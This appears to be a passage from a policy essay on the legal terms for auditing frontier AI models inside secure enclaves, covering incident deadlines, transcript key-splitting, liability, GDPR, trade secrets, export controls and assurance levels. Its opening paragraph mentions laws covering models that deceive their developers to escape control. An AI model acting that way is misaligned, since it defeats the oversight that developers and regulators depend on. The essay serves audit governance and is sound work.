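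A dangerous answer in a test may not count as an incident. The EU deadlines apply when a model has contributed to actual harm or a serious security breach. Illinois also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, but this could be months after the test.

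The parties can fill the gap themselves by having the enclave send a fixed warning to both sides if any answer crosses an agreed threshold. The enclave could also split the key to the encrypted transcripts three ways instead of two, so that any two of the auditor, the provider and a regulator could open them. The provider then couldn't block an investigation by refusing to cooperate. But the provider and the regulator could read the auditor's questions without the auditor's consent, so the auditor would have to trust the regulator.

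The contract should also allow the auditor to warn a named authority. US trade-secret law protects people who confidentially report suspected legal violations to the government, but a model can have a dangerous ability without anyone having broken the law.

### Who pays if the enclave fails

If the enclave failed, the loss could far exceed the cost of the audit. Chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks, and cloud contracts usually limit the host's liability. A small nonprofit auditor couldn't compensate a provider for the loss of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

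The fairest rule is probably to make each party liable for what it controls. The host would answer for the server room, and the auditor and the provider would each answer for leaks caused by their own code. A small auditor would need its liability capped at an amount it could insure. If an unknown flaw in the chip caused the leak, each side might have to bear its own losses.

Proving who caused a leak may be hard. An auditor can add a unique nonsense phrase, called a canary string, to each run's prompts. If a later model can complete the phrase, the prompts from that run probably entered its training data, but this wouldn't reveal who took them.

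*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. These should avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody would be responsible for the harm. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage intends such protection for auditors whose findings a company would rather not hear. Safe harbours would protect honest auditors from retaliation, but they wouldn't settle who pays if model weights are stolen.

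### Personal data in prompts and logs

A test set might contain real medical records or private messages, and a model might repeat personal details it memorised in training. An enclave helps keep this data secure, but running a test on the data still counts as processing under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The auditor needs a legal basis for using it and should use no more than the test requires.

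A provider may share these duties even if it never sees the prompts. The EU's Court of Justice has held that organisations can be jointly responsible for personal data without all having access to it. A provider that helped design a test on patients' records might therefore be jointly responsible with the auditor. The two would need to agree who answers patients' requests to see or delete their data. If they had split the key to the transcripts, both would have to take part in any search.

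It's less clear whether the host is handling personal data. In 2025, the same court held that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. A host could make a similar argument about encrypted memory, but known physical attacks on enclaves weaken it. It's safer to assume that the host is processing personal data and sign the contract that the GDPR requires.

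Using records of invented people avoids most of these problems. The auditor should use real records only if the test depends on them, and should delete them from its logs as soon as the rules on evidence allow.

### Trade secrets

In both the EU and the United States, information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A properly checked enclave should help either side show that it has taken those steps.

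The law gives weaker protection against someone who works out the secret. Both systems generally allow people to study a product they obtained lawfully, unless they have agreed not to. An auditor that reconstructed some of the weights from activations could claim to have done just that. Limits on the enclave's output make reconstruction harder but not illegal, so the contract should forbid the auditor to reconstruct the weights and the provider to reconstruct the questions.

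### When loading a file is an export

Export controls can apply to data as well as goods. Under US rules, sending controlled technical data abroad is normally an export, and so is showing it to a foreign national inside the United States. In an enclave audit, the provider's weights, the auditor's prompts and the model's answers might all cross a border.

The US export rules for commercial technology have an exception for encrypted data. Broadly, sending unclassified technology abroad doesn't count as an export if it stays encrypted all the way to the intended recipient and no third party gets the key. The encryption must also meet a set standard, and the sender must not intentionally store the data in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo.

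An encrypted file on a foreign server could meet these conditions, but the enclave has to decrypt the file to run the test, and the exception doesn't mention enclaves. The owner could argue that nobody abroad can read the data. The government could reply that the data is in usable form on a foreign company's machine, and that the company might be able to attack the hardware. Without official guidance, the parties should assume they may need a licence to load controlled data.

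Export controls don't necessarily cover model weights. In January 2025, the Commerce Department added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to its control list, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. On the day it uploads the weights, a provider should check which controls apply to its model and the destination.

The model's answers need a separate export check. If a US model gave a foreign auditor controlled details of a missile design, sending the transcript could require a licence even if the weights had stayed in the United States. EU rules also treat sending controlled technology electronically to a country outside the EU as an export. It often makes sense to put the enclave in the country where the most tightly controlled material already is, and bring the other side's data there.

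### Standards and assurance levels

With shared standards, each pair of organisations would not have to settle these questions alone. The research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined could help produce these standards. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the partners will use PySyft to run evaluations that are secure enough for developers and data owners and scientifically rigorous enough for researchers.

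Any resulting standards would be voluntary, but they could matter in Illinois, where developers must explain how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks and auditors must follow best practices. If NIST recommended a procedure for enclave tests, a developer would find it harder to justify using a weaker one.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend level 1, the best current practice, as a starting point for all advanced AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors use more non-public information and look at the company more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

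An enclave reduces an auditor's reliance on the provider's promises, but it wouldn't move an audit up a level by itself, because the levels also depend on how much of the company the auditor examines. The Gemini pilot covered only one model's answers to a set of prompts. MINT Research is too generous when it says the method turns the framework into a "working design". Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that isolated tests of models can't support every claim about a company's safety.

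They also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. An enclave audit could support this well if the parties tie its result to the deployed weights and settings.

More detailed standards are still at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard is AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". He wants a more demanding one that covers practical matters such as whether auditors should work on site or use company laptops. Such a standard could also specify when an audit needs an enclave and who may host one.

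### Terms the contract still needs

Until such standards exist, the auditor and the provider have to settle the following points themselves, and include the host on any point that involves its duties.

| Subject | What the contract should settle |
|---|---|
| Results | Who receives them and in what format; who may publish or redact them |
| Machine | Which hosts, chips and countries are acceptable; who verifies the attestation |
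| Stopped runs | Who may stop a run, and whether the auditor may report it |
| Reuse | A ban on training on the questions or reconstructing either side's secrets |
| Evidence | How long each side keeps its records, and the provider keeps the tested weights |
| Transcripts | Who holds shares of the key, and what would justify opening them |
| Warnings | Which findings the auditor must report, to whom and how quickly |
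| Legal demands | What each side does if a court or regulator asks for secret material |
| Personal data | Who is responsible for it, answers requests and deletes it |
| Exports | Who checks the rules and obtains any licence |
| Failures | How soon each party reports a leak, and who pays, up to what limit |
| Fees | Who pays for the audit, with no payment that depends on the result |

The order of steps can also matter. In Illinois, the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the full one. The auditor should remove its own secrets before handing the report over, because the developer will have read them by the time the two sides discuss redactions.
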